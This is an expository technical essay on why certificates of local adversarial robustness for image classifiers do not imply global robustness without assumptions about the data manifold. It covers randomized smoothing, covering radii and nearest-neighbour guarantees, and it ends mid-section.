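# Why local adversarial robustness guarantees do not imply global robustness without assumptions on the data manifold

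## Local certificates, global robustness and the data manifold

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone slightly alters its input. Neural networks trained in the ordinary way mostly lack it. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes the standard case, in which an adversary makes an imperceptible change to an image that the network classifies correctly, and the network then assigns it the wrong class. The altered image is an *adversarial example*, an input changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong although its true class is the same.

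Many early defences were heuristics that stronger attacks later defeated, so some researchers turned to proof. A *certificate* proves that a classifier's output stays constant in a small region around one particular input. But a classifier in use also receives inputs that nobody has certified. What the existing certificates imply about those inputs depends largely on where natural inputs lie among all possible ones.

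### Classifiers, balls and local robustness

A classifier's input is a list of d numbers, or a point in R^d, where d is called the *ambient dimension*. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has d = 784, and a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has d = 3,072. The classifier computes a score f_i(x) for each class i and outputs F(x), the class with the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of points where the output switches from one class to another.

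Defining "slightly" requires a measure of distance. The *ball of radius ε* around x contains every input x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where ‖·‖ is a chosen norm. The L2 norm gives straight-line distance, and the L-infinity norm gives the largest change to any single coordinate, so in the plane an L2 ball is a disc and an L-infinity ball is a square. Cohen and colleagues calculate that, when pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker limited to an L2 radius of 1 can change one pixel by its whole range of 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

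Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, define *local robustness* at a point x with radius ε as follows:

for every x′, if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then F(x′) = F(x).

This formula does not include the true class of x. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) does include it, requiring the output to equal the correct label throughout the ball. The difference is easy to overlook on a labelled test set, but it matters a good deal for a new, unlabelled input. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest change of class, whether or not the predicted class is right, so an adversarial example can itself have a certificate. Their extreme case is a useless classifier that outputs the same class for every input and therefore has a certificate at every point.

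### How certificates are computed

Most deterministic certification methods examine the margin f_y(x′) − f_j(x′), the score of the predicted class y minus the score of another class j. If the smallest margin in the ball is positive for every other class, the predicted class is the same throughout the ball.

*Exact verification* either proves the ball safe or establishes that it contains an input with a different output. The problem is NP-complete for common networks, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) adds that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee even a constant fraction of the radius that exact verification would certify. The leading tools use branch and bound. They compute an easily computed bound on the margin and, where it is too loose, split the problem into cases and bound each case separately.

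Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN, a tool of this type, won the year's contest. In the regular track, the networks for two standard image datasets, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. The extended track includes a network of 138 million parameters, with tasks that range from altering one pixel to altering all 150,528 pixel values. A typical task is still to check one network on a single ball of fixed radius ε around one image, within a time limit.

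The bounds that are fast to compute come from *bound propagation*, which pushes the whole ball through the network layer by layer and keeps an outer estimate of the values each layer can take. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy network that shows why these bounds can be loose. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. One hidden unit computes x₁ + x₂, the other computes x₁ − x₂ or zero, whichever is larger, and the output is their sum. The first unit never exceeds 2 and the second never exceeds 1, so bound propagation gives an upper bound of 3 on the output. But the two units peak at different inputs, and the output never exceeds 2. A proof that needed the output to stay below 2.5 would fail with the bound of 3, even though the output meets the requirement. Bound propagation on its own can therefore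 fail to certify a ball that is safe.

*Randomized smoothing* takes another route and builds a new classifier. Starting from any base classifier f, it adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input many times, runs f on each noisy copy and outputs the most frequent class. Suppose that class comes up with probability at least p_A and every other class with probability at most p_B. Cohen and colleagues prove that the smoothed classifier then gives the same output everywhere within L2 distance

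R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64. The reason is that shifting the centre of the noise by less than R cannot move enough probability to overturn the majority, even for the least favourable f. Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it from samples. In the 2019 experiments that meant 100,000 noisy copies per image and at most a 0.1% chance that a given certificate was wrong. The certificate belongs to the smoothed classifier; the base network f gets none.

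Papers usually summarise local certificates with one number, *certified accuracy*. At radius r, this is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least r. Cohen and colleagues certified a classifier on 500 test images from the ImageNet photograph dataset and reached 49% at an L2 radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3. The 49% therefore represents about 245 balls in a space of about 150,000 dimensions, and it doesn't measure robustness outside those balls.

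### Four senses of global robustness

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, state that even if every neighbourhood in a set is robust, the neighbourhoods outside the set may not be. The property we would want instead is called global robustness, but people use the term in different ways. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reviews several definitions, one of which covers only a finite set of points. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) uses a condition with two parameters, ε and δ, that relates several runs of the network. To discuss what certificates imply, we need separate names for four senses of the term.

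1. **Robustness everywhere.** For all inputs x and x′ in R^d, if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then F(x) = F(x′).
2. **Robustness with abstention.** The same, except where the classifier declines to name a class or has low confidence.
3. **Robustness in the tube.** The classifier gives the correct output at every input within distance ε of the data manifold, the surface on or near which natural inputs are assumed to lie.
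4. **Robustness at a fresh draw.** If x comes at random from the data distribution, the classifier is locally robust at x with radius ε with probability at least 1 − η, for some small η.

No classifier that outputs more than one class can satisfy sense 1. The output must change somewhere on the straight line between two inputs that the classifier assigns to different classes, and points on either side of that change can be arbitrarily close together. Leino and colleagues, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, and Athavale and colleagues all start from this observation and weaken the requirement.

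Several papers weaken the definition of global robustness in different ways. Leino and colleagues add an extra output, abstention, and require only that two inputs within ε of each other never receive two different named classes. The classifier must therefore abstain on a strip at least ε wide between the regions of any two classes. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen define confidence as the lead of the top score over the next one, and require a constant output only around inputs where that lead is large enough. Athavale and colleagues distinguish two versions of the confidence condition. Suppose a network labels a photograph "dog" with 95% confidence, and altering a few pixels changes that to "cat" with 60% confidence. This counts as a violation if only the original input must have high confidence, but not if both inputs must. They prefer the second, more permissive version because a system can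 send low-confidence cases to a person.

A classifier can satisfy sense 2 by abstaining on every input, or by assigning every input the same wrong class, because none of these definitions refers to the correct class. As Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen note, the property also covers meaningless noise as well as meaningful images, because there is generally no formal description of the meaningful ones. A data manifold is an attempt to supply such a description, or at least to assume one.

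*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) defines robustness in sense 3. The adversary may start from any point on the manifold, including points that are in no dataset, and move up to ε in any direction. The classifier must be correct at every point the adversary can reach.

Sense 4 allows exceptions if they are rare under the data distribution. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) takes this approach, drawing inputs from a program that generates data and estimating the risk of a violation over those inputs. This comes close to what designers seem to want. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes the aim as understanding local robustness in all the "relevant" balls. But the guarantee depends on how closely the sampling distribution matches the inputs the classifier later receives, and an attacker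 has an incentive to look for the exceptions.

### Two lines in the plane

Two parallel line segments in the plane (d = 2), with horizontal coordinate t and height y, are enough to define the geometry. Inputs of class A lie on the segment at height 0, from t = 0 to t = 9. Inputs of class B lie directly above, on the segment at height 2. Each segment has four training points, at t = 0, 3, 6 and 9. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell use the same arrangement in higher dimensions, with two flat sheets in place of the segments.

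Together the segments form the *data manifold*. A manifold is a smooth shape that looks flat close up, and its *intrinsic dimension* k is the number of independent directions in which one can move without leaving it. A surface has k = 2, and a curve has k = 1, as do the segments here. The *codimension*, d − k, is the number of independent directions that lead off the manifold, which is 1 here. If colour images with 3,072 coordinates lay on a manifold of intrinsic dimension 20, the codimension would be 3,052.

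A perturbation that moves the training point (3, 0) to (3.4, 0) is *on-manifold*, because the result is another possible natural input of class A. One that moves it to (3, 0.4) is *off-manifold*, because no natural input lies there. Class A is still the right answer at (3, 0.4), since that point is much closer to the lower segment than to the upper one.

The *separation radius* is half the smallest distance between the manifolds of different classes. The two segments are 2 apart, so their separation radius is 1, which limits how robust a correct classifier can be. Leino and colleagues prove that two inputs with different outputs, both locally robust with radius ε, must lie more than 2ε apart. The facing points (3, 0) and (3, 2) can therefore both be robust, each with its own class, only if ε is below 1.

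Let ε = 0.5 under the L2 norm. The *tube* is the set of all inputs within 0.5 of some point of the manifold. It forms a strip one unit high, with rounded ends, around each segment. Suppose a classifier outputs A below height 1 and B at height 1 or above. It does not satisfy robustness everywhere, because (4, 0.9) and (4, 1.1) are 0.2 apart and get different outputs. If it abstains between heights 0.75 and 1.25, it satisfies robustness with abstention. Its output is correct throughout the tube, which does not reach the abstaining strip. It is also locally robust at a fresh draw with probability 1, whatever the distribution of inputs along the segments, because a ball of radius 0.5 around any point of a segment stays on the correct side of height 1.

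Certificates alone provide much less information than this. Suppose each of the eight training points has a certificate of radius 0.5 for the correct class. The certificates fix the output inside eight discs. The four discs around the lower segment lie wholly inside the tube and fill about a third of it, with a total area of about 3.1 compared with the tube's 9.8. The point (1.5, 0) is on the segment and is a natural input of class A, but it is in none of the discs, so the certificates are compatible with any output there.

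More training points help, but they can still leave part of the tube uncovered. A *δ-cover* is a finite set of points such that every point of the manifold lies within distance δ of one of them. The four points on the lower segment, with their counterparts above, form a 1.5-cover. Ten points on each segment, at t = 0, 1, 2, ..., 9, form a 0.5-cover. The discs of radius 0.5 now touch, and every natural input is inside one, but about a fifth of the tube is outside them all. For example, the point (0.5, 0.4) is in the tube because it is only 0.4 from the lower segment, but it is outside every disc because it is about 0.64 from the nearest training point. This example is in the plane, where there is only one off-manifold direction. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell show that, for a fixed number of points, the covered share of the tube shrinks towards zero as the codimension grows.

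This example assumes that the classes lie on clean, separate manifolds, that every natural input falls exactly on them, and that their location is known. For photographs, all of this is conjecture. Even under these assumptions, the eight certificates do not distinguish the good classifier from one that outputs B in a small patch around (1.5, 0). Something else has to rule out the patch, such as a fact about the manifold, how the points were chosen, or the classifier itself. The question is therefore which of the four senses of global robustness follows for a given classifier from certificates of known radius at n points, and under what assumption.

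## Why certificates at finitely many points leave other inputs open

The patch around (1.5, 0) is one case of a general construction. Let F be a classifier with certificates at n inputs, and let U be the union of the n certified balls. Let G be a second classifier that agrees with F on U and outputs anything elsewhere. Each certificate concerns only the points in its ball, where F and G agree, so every certificate that is true of F is also true of G.

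G can also match F at the uncertified test inputs, because these are finitely many isolated points. F and G then have the same test accuracy and certified accuracy, but G may still be wrong at every other natural input.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, raised this problem early on. They tested one network from a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system at five arbitrary inputs, asking whether any class score could change by 0.01 or more within a distance of 0.018. Changes this large were possible within that distance of two of the inputs, which checking only the other three would not have revealed. They left open how to choose the points, and Athavale and colleagues report that in 2026 most verification methods still check only the surroundings of inputs fixed in advance.

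### Can a real network be altered this way?

A network can closely approximate G. Its scores are continuous, so they cannot jump at the edge of a ball, but they can change steeply in a thin shell just outside it. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) proves that for any continuous function on a bounded, closed domain, there is a ReLU network (one whose units replace negative values with zero) that approximates it as closely as desired. Interval bound propagation, the simplest kind of bound propagation, also gives nearly exact bounds for this network. Applying the theorem to the margin of an altered two-class classifier gives an ordinary network that fails outside the balls but can still be certified inside them with little computation. The theorem shows that such a network exists but gives no reason to think that training would find it.

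Randomized smoothing is a partial exception, because a smoothed classifier cannot be just any function. Cohen and colleagues prove that their radius R is the largest that can be certified from the class probabilities at x, because for every perturbation longer than R, some base classifier has those same probabilities but changes the smoothed output at the perturbed point. In the two-class case, that base classifier has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the perturbation. The class just beyond the ball therefore remains open, but smoothing does limit how fast the probabilities change. In the earlier example with a radius of about 0.64, the probability of the top class cannot drop from 0.9 to below 0.1 until a distance of 1.28. This limit comes from the way the classifier was built, and the list of certified balls alone does not include it.

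The same list is also compatible with a well-behaved classifier. Leino and colleagues construct a classifier that gives the same outputs as the original at a finite set of certified points. Its decision boundary runs midway between neighbouring points of different classes, and its score rises at a constant rate with distance from the boundary. The alteration argument therefore proves only that the certificates don't determine how a classifier behaves between the balls, not that trained networks fail there.

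### A positive radius at every input forces a constant output

Certifying more points shrinks the region outside the balls, so one might hope for a certificate at every input. No useful classifier can have that. Suppose F is locally robust with the same radius ε > 0 at every point of R^d, or of the cube of all images with pixel values from 0 to 1. Take any two inputs a and b, choose a whole number m that is at least ‖b − a‖/ε, and mark the points

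z_j = a + (j/m)(b − a), for j = 0, 1, ..., m

along the straight line between them. Each point is ‖b − a‖/m from the next, which is at most ε. So z_1 lies in the ball around z_0 and gets the same output, z_2 lies in the ball around z_1 and gets the same output again, and so on to the end. Hence F(a) = F(b). Since a and b were arbitrary, F gives one output for every input.

The walk is short because no two images in the cube are more than 1 apart under the L-infinity norm. With ε = 8/255, a radius researchers often use for small colour images, 32 steps are enough to turn any image into any other. The midpoint of a walk from a photograph of a cat to one of a ship looks like a double exposure of the two.

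Letting the radius vary between inputs does not make the classifier robust everywhere, because no positive radius works at a point where the output switches. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, by Izza and Marques-Silva, gives an example in which the classifier's input is a single number. The training data are 0, 0.3 and 0.4 for one class and 0.7 and 1 for the other, and standard software places the boundary at about 0.6946. The classifier is locally robust at the training point 0.7 for any radius below 0.0054, but it is not robust at the boundary for any positive radius.

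Digital images are discrete, since each pixel takes one of 256 levels. The walk still works if ε allows a change of at least one level. If ε is smaller, the argument fails because each ball contains only its own centre.

The certificate at 0.7 is true of inputs near 0.7, even though there is a fragile point at 0.6946. These results therefore don't support the much stronger conclusion of Izza and Marques-Silva, who call efforts to certify robustness futile and hold that any classifier declared locally robust is guaranteed not to be. Their proof does refute the claim that a classifier is robust within some positive radius of *every* input, which is how they read a loosely worded definition by Cohen and colleagues. But a competition that checks particular images doesn't depend on that claim.

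The walk also works only if robustness is required at every intermediate input. Between the two segments in the plane, it has to cross a gap with no natural inputs, where the output may change or the classifier may abstain. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by replacing "every input" with draws from a data distribution.

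### Certifying each input as it arrives

Instead of certifying inputs in advance, a system could run the certifier on each new input and act only if the radius is large enough. This would avoid the alteration argument, because the system would never rely on an uncertified input. However, a certificate only establishes that the prediction is stable around the input, and a stable prediction can still be wrong.

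Suppose an attacker changes x into x′, and the system certifies x′ with radius r. If the attacker moved x by no more than r, then x and x′ get the same output. If the classifier was also right about x, and the change did not alter the true class, the output for x′ is right. The certificate does not guarantee any of these three conditions. Cullen and colleagues stress this gap between stability and correctness, and conclude that certified robustness is far from ready for wide use in securing AI systems.

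Attackers can break the first condition. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, designed an attack that makes large changes to an image that people hardly notice. It drops the usual limit on the norm of the perturbation and instead penalises changes that are rough, shift the overall colour or treat the colour channels differently. The resulting perturbation tends to be a smooth pattern of lightening and darkening. To fool randomized smoothing, the attack searches for a pattern that makes the base network assign the same wrong class to hundreds of noisy copies of the image.

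For smoothed classifiers on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, attacked, misclassified images had larger certified radii on average than natural images at all four noise levels tested. At σ = 0.5, the average was 0.65 for attacked images and 0.47 for natural ones. The result was weaker on ImageNet, where attacked images had about the same radii as natural ones at σ = 0.25 and clearly smaller radii at σ = 0.5 and σ = 1, although the attack there tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes. All of these certificates could be true, because the attack had moved each image farther than the certified radius, but a large radius did not indicate that the label was right.

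Certificates can also help an attacker, who can skip searching within the certified radius because no perturbation that small changes the output. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) describes an attack that uses this information and finds the smallest adversarial perturbation 74% more often than comparable attacks.

The third condition, that the true class stays the same, fails when the certified ball is too large. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) examined a classifier for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with 87% certified accuracy at an L-infinity radius of 0.4. They altered digits by hand within that radius, and in 88% of cases people saw a different digit. The classifier agreed with the people on only 12% of the altered images. An automated version of the attack was less effective, with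 60% agreement. In both cases the certificates correctly guaranteed that the classifier's output would not change, so they guaranteed the wrong answer wherever the ball included images of another digit.

Inputs that have nothing to do with the classifier's task can have certificates too. *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance* (Franco, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this for ReLU networks, showing that certification becomes easy sufficiently far from the training data. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides, and inside each region every class score is a linear function plus a constant. As an input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, αx eventually enters one region and stays there. In that region, for almost every x, one class's lead over the others grows with α while the slopes of the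 scores stay fixed. A perturbation of any given size therefore eventually becomes too small to overturn the lead, as long as the ball of perturbed inputs around αx fits inside the region.

Images never get that far, because their pixel values stay between 0 and 1, as Franco and colleagues acknowledge. Their results on real images are mixed. They trained a network on traffic signs, together with unrelated photographs meant to teach it to recognise foreign inputs. In random pairs of a traffic sign and a CIFAR-10 photograph, the sign had the larger certified radius only about 19% of the time, so the network was usually more stable on images unrelated to its task. With three other training methods, the figure was between 55% and 60%, slightly above chance. Franco and colleagues take the 19% result as confirmation of the theorem. That seems generous, since only one of the four training methods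 produced it and all the images lie inside the unit cube.

They also report the best evidence for certifying inputs as they arrive. On ordinary test images of traffic signs, requiring a modest certified radius removed about 75% of the misclassified images and only about 11% of the correctly classified ones. Certificates can therefore help filter out errors when inputs come from the same source as the test set. But this relies on an observed correlation, and the attack by Ghiasi and colleagues breaks it by producing misclassified inputs with large certified radii.

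### The balls fill almost none of the cube

Suppose someone sets these problems aside and certifies all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images in advance. Each image has 3,072 coordinates, and each is certified for its correct class at an L-infinity radius of 8/255. No existing method achieves this for every image.

An L-infinity ball of this radius is a box with sides of length 16/255, and part of the box may stick out of the unit cube. Its share of the cube is therefore at most (16/255)^3072. The logarithm of 16/255 to base 10 is about −1.2024, and multiplying by 3,072 gives −3,693.8. For 50,000 balls, add the logarithm of 50,000, which is about 4.7. Even if no two balls overlap, the total is at most

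50,000 × (16/255)^3072 ≈ 10^−3689.

Covering the whole cube would take more than 10^3693 balls. The 50,000 balls would contain at most about one in 10^3613 of the possible digital images, so counting images instead of measuring volume changes little. Even if the radius were increased to 0.25, at which an attacker could ruin most photographs, the 50,000 balls would fill no more than about 10^−920 of the cube.

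Given these numbers, local certificates cannot practically establish robustness at every input. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen give the high dimension of the input space as one reason why no practical finite set of neighbourhoods can cover it. But a designer may not care about every possible input.

### Which inputs matter?

Nearly all of the cube is noise. An image whose 3,072 values are chosen independently and at random looks like television static. *Recomposed realities* (2025) puts the number of possible one-megapixel greyscale images at 2^8,000,000, of which only a tiny fraction resemble photographs. *Learning to See by Looking at Noise* (2021) describes several regularities that photographs have and static lacks, including a consistent relation between the strength of coarse and fine detail. Nobody using an image classifier will submit static, so it hardly matters that no certificate covers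 it.

Volume is unintuitive in high dimensions. A box that spans 99.9% of the range of every coordinate fills less than 5% of a cube with 3,072 dimensions. A set can also have zero volume and still contain everything of interest. The two segments in the plane, for example, have zero area. The figure of 10^−3689 is therefore compatible with the balls covering all natural images or almost none.

This is a good reply to the volume calculation, but it rests on an assumption about which inputs matter, and that assumption is not yet precise enough for a proof. The reply also doesn't show that the balls contain those inputs. For example, a photograph brightened by 9 of its 255 levels looks almost the same, but it lies outside the ball of radius 8/255 around the original.

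The narrowest choice is to count only inputs that the data source could produce. This excludes most of the inputs certification is meant to cover, because an adversarial example is usually one that an attacker computes and no camera would record. Tramèr and colleagues imagine an ideal labeller who gives every recognisable input its true class and puts the rest in a "garbage class". Many of the inputs that receive a real label never come from the data distribution, and a robust classifier should still classify them correctly.

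Including every input that people can label is closer to the goal, but nobody can specify that set. A better distance measure would not easily solve the problem either. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance under which inputs of the same class are always closer together than inputs of different classes is as hard as classification itself. With such a distance, one could classify any new input by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

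Even images that look like noise may deserve attention in some systems. *High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes how to start from random noise and adjust the pixels until a network assigns the image to a chosen class with high probability, although people may still see nothing in it. These images are not adversarial examples in the sense used here, because they have no true class. They would do little harm in a photo album, but they could let an intruder open a lock that is meant to open only for a particular face.

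A probability distribution over inputs avoids the need for a sharp line around which inputs count. Izza and Marques-Silva object that a distribution makes some inputs unlikely but not impossible, and that someone has to infer it from a negligible fraction of the input space. The first objection is most serious when an attacker chooses the input.

What n certificates can prove depends on which inputs matter. If those inputs form the tube around a data manifold, the proof depends on how the certified points are spaced along the manifold and how much of the tube their balls fill. If the inputs are fresh draws from a distribution, it depends on whether the certified points came from that distribution too.

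## How a manifold assumption extends local guarantees

A certificate at one point implies smaller certificates at the points around it. Suppose a classifier's output is constant within distance r of a training point x, and let m be an input at distance t < r from x. The ball of radius r − t around m lies inside the ball of radius r around x, so the output is constant there too, and m is certified without running a certifier on it. If every natural input lies close enough to a certified training point, every natural input has such a certificate.

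### From certified points to a certified tube

Suppose the training points of each class form a δ-cover of that class's manifold. Suppose also that each training point has a certificate of radius r for its correct class, with r larger than δ. Take any input q in the tube of radius r − δ. By definition, some natural input m lies within r − δ of q, and some training point x of the same class as m lies within δ of m. The triangle inequality then gives

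‖q − x‖ ≤ ‖q − m‖ + ‖m − x‖ ≤ (r − δ) + δ = r.

So q lies inside the certified ball around x, and the classifier labels it correctly. Finitely many certificates therefore guarantee that the classifier is correct throughout the tube of radius r − δ, which is global robustness in sense 3. The argument works under any norm, as long as the tube, the cover and the certificates all use the same one.

In the example with two line segments, ten training points spaced one unit apart on each segment form a 0.5-cover. Certificates of radius 0.5 then guarantee only the segments themselves (a tube of radius zero), while certificates of radius 0.9 guarantee a tube of radius 0.4.

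The bound is conservative here because the segments are straight. A step off a segment is perpendicular to a step along it, so Pythagoras's theorem can replace the triangle inequality. With a training point at each end, the guaranteed tube has radius √(r² − δ²), which is about 0.75 for r = 0.9. A curved manifold may require the more conservative bound.

### What the result depends on

The proof doesn't require the manifold to be smooth or low-dimensional, so it would also work for the whole cube of possible images. But a δ-cover of the cube would need an impractically large number of points. Low intrinsic dimension reduces that number.

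Adding data points shrinks the covering radius slowly when the manifold's dimension is high. Reznikov and Saff (2015), in *The covering radius of randomly distributed points on a manifold*, study this radius, the smallest δ for which n random points form a δ-cover. For points drawn uniformly from a closed, smooth manifold of dimension k, the expected δ shrinks in proportion to (log n / n)^(1/k). Even with the best placement of n points, δ is at least a constant times n^(−1/k). The manifold assumption helps because the exponent depends on k rather than on the ambient dimension d. But if k = 20, going from 50,000 points to 50 million reduces δ by only about 27%, assuming the formula already holds at those sizes.

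Uneven sampling makes this worse. Reznikov and Saff give the example of a line segment plus one isolated point that the sampling never hits. δ never falls below 1, however many points one draws from the segment. A kind of image that the data source rarely produces has the same effect on a training set. No one can confirm a δ-cover from the training points alone, because a gap between them may be a gap in the sample or in the manifold.

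The result also needs the classes to be separated, which the certificates already ensure. Let s be the separation radius, so that the closest natural inputs from different classes are 2s apart. Each of these inputs has a training point of its own class within δ, so the two training points are at most 2s + 2δ apart. By Leino and colleagues' result, they must be more than 2r apart if both certificates hold. Therefore r < s + δ, and the guaranteed tube's radius, r − δ, is less than s, the limit on how robust a correct classifier can be across all natural inputs.

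The separation radius depends on the norm, and the best boundary under one norm can be poor under another. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove this for two concentric spheres, one for each class. If the spheres have radii 1 and 3, the best boundary under the L2 norm is the sphere of radius 2, which is 1 away from both classes. The best boundary under the L-infinity norm comes much closer to the inner sphere in places, to a distance of about 0.05 in 3,072 dimensions by their formula. A tube certified under L-infinity may therefore offer little protection against a perturbation measured in L2.

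Wrong labels break the last step of the proof, because q then gets the wrong class from a mislabelled training point. In a dense sample, though, an isolated wrong label conflicts with the other certificates. If a class's manifold is connected and δ is smaller than r, the ball around a mislabelled point overlaps the ball around a correctly labelled neighbour. The classifier cannot give two outputs in the overlap, so at least one of the two certificates must fail. A cluster of wrong labels could still have consistent certificates for the wrong class.

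Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, prove that a classifier that fits enough wrong labels is very likely to be vulnerable to small perturbations. Let N be the number of balls of radius ρ/2 needed to cover all natural inputs, and let ν be the share of training labels flipped at random. Once the number of training points reaches a multiple of (N/ν) log N, any classifier that fits all of them is very likely to have an adversarial risk of at least 1/4, meaning that at least a quarter of fresh inputs have a misclassified point within distance ρ. This happens because enough of the balls then contain a mislabelled training point, and any two inputs in the same ball are at most ρ apart. Denser sampling therefore helps only if the labels are right or the classifier does not fit the wrong ones.

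When N is large, this theorem applies only at enormous sample sizes. For MNIST, covering the whole cube with ρ = 0.2 under L-infinity would require about 10^784 samples, but in experiments label noise damaged robustness with only 50,000. Paleka and Sanyal conclude that something about how networks learn must amplify the damage. They also found that human labelling mistakes did less harm than random label flips at the same rate.

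Finally, to guarantee robustness ε in the tube, the general proof needs certificates with a larger radius, r = ε + δ. The usual practice of certifying at ε doesn't account for the distance between a natural input and the nearest training point. Increasing r is hard when it is already near the separation radius, because the decision boundary then has to stay in a thin layer midway between the classes. For two concentric spheres, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that a ReLU network with a boundary in a sufficiently thin layer must have a number of linear regions that grows exponentially with d.

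### Nearest neighbours need fewer training points

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compare two ways of learning from the same kind of sample. The first, a ball-based learner, is an idealised version of *adversarial training*, in which a network trains on perturbed copies of its training images. This learner outputs the correct class at every point within s of each training point, where s is the separation radius, and may output anything elsewhere. The second is a *nearest-neighbour classifier*, which gives each input the label of the closest training point.

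Their theorem gives a sufficient sampling condition for each to be correct throughout the tube of radius ε, where ε is less than s:

- for the ball-based learner, δ ≤ s − ε;
- for the nearest-neighbour classifier, δ ≤ 2(s − ε).

The first condition is the tube result above with r = s. For the second, take an input q in the tube of class A. As before, some training point of class A lies within ε + δ of q. Since q is within ε of class A and the classes are 2s apart, every natural input of another class is at least 2s − ε from q. The nearest training point therefore belongs to class A if ε + δ < 2s − ε. This rearranges to the stated condition, apart from possible ties.

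The nearest-neighbour classifier can tolerate gaps twice as wide because it only compares distances, so the nearest training point of the correct class can be far away as long as those of the other class are farther. The ball-based learner needs a training point of the correct class within a fixed distance, however far away the other class is.

The eight training points on the two segments, three units apart on each, show both the advantage and its limits. The input (1.5, 0.5) is about 1.58 from the nearest training point of class A, outside even a ball of radius 1, the largest the separation allows, so a ball-based learner may output anything there. The nearest-neighbour classifier gets it right, since the nearest point of class B is about 2.12 away. It is right throughout the tube because the two rows of training points are mirror images, which puts the boundary exactly midway between them.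 However, a ninth training point at (1.5, 2), correctly labelled B, would be only 1.5 from (1.5, 0.5), so the nearest-neighbour classifier would get this input wrong. The theorem's condition rules out such errors, but it fails here because δ = 1.5 is more than 2(1 − 0.5) = 1.

#### An exponential gap on two flats

A factor of two in δ becomes a very large factor in the number of training points when k is large. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell show this with two parallel k-dimensional flats at distance 2, the higher-dimensional version of the two segments, so s = 1. On a flat, an input in the tube can be as far as √(ε² + δ²) from the nearest training point of its class. The ball-based learner needs this to be at most 1, and the nearest-neighbour classifier needs it to be at most 2 − ε. Solving for δ gives

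ball-based: δ ≤ √(1 − ε²); nearest neighbour: δ ≤ 2√(1 − ε).

Both conditions are also necessary if the classifier has to be right wherever the other class's points are placed and however it behaves outside the balls. For example, suppose k = 1, ε = 0.5, and each segment has length 9 with a training point at each end. With even spacing, seven points per segment meet the condition for balls, and five meet the condition for nearest neighbours.

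The number of points in the smallest δ-cover of a flat grows like 1/δ^k. The ratio of the two sample sizes is therefore about

(2√(1 − ε) / √(1 − ε²))^k = 2^k / (1 + ε)^(k/2) ≥ 2^(k/2).

With k = 20 the final bound is 1,024, and at ε = 0.5 the ratio is about 18,000. These figures hold only up to a constant factor, because the size of the smallest cover is known only to that precision. The original theorem omits this qualification, but Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019) include it when they restate the result in *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*.

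They explain the gap with *Voronoi cells*. The Voronoi cell of a training point is the set of all inputs closer to it than to any other training point, and a nearest-neighbour classifier gives the whole cell one label. When the sample is dense, each cell is narrow along the manifold and long in directions off it. The cells fill the space, including the whole tube, whereas balls extend equally far in every direction and leave parts of the space uncovered.

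This does not make nearest neighbours a practical solution. With ε = 0, the theorem implies that a nearest-neighbour classifier makes no mistakes on natural inputs when δ < 2s. So if it makes mistakes on correctly labelled test data, either the sample is too sparse or the classes are too close together for the theorem to apply.

Noise in the inputs weakens the guarantee relatively little. If the training points lie within τ of the manifold instead of exactly on it, the nearest-neighbour condition tightens to δ ≤ 2(s − ε) − τ. Uncertain labels are a more serious problem. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) shows that, under some continuity conditions, copying the label of the single nearest point is inherently non-robust wherever the same input could belong to either class. Near such an input, a dense sample contains points with both labels.

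### How much of the tube do the balls fill?

The tube result can seem to conflict with another theorem by Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, which shows that balls around training points fill almost none of the tube. For example, suppose the data lie on a flat of dimension k = 20 in a space of dimension d = 3,072, the dimension of CIFAR-10 images.

If the training points form a regular grid on the flat, with spacing Δ, the inputs on the flat farthest from the grid are the centres of its cubes, at a distance of √k·Δ/2 from the nearest training points. Balls of radius r around the training points therefore just cover the flat if Δ = 2r/√k, or about 0.45r, and at that spacing they overlap heavily.

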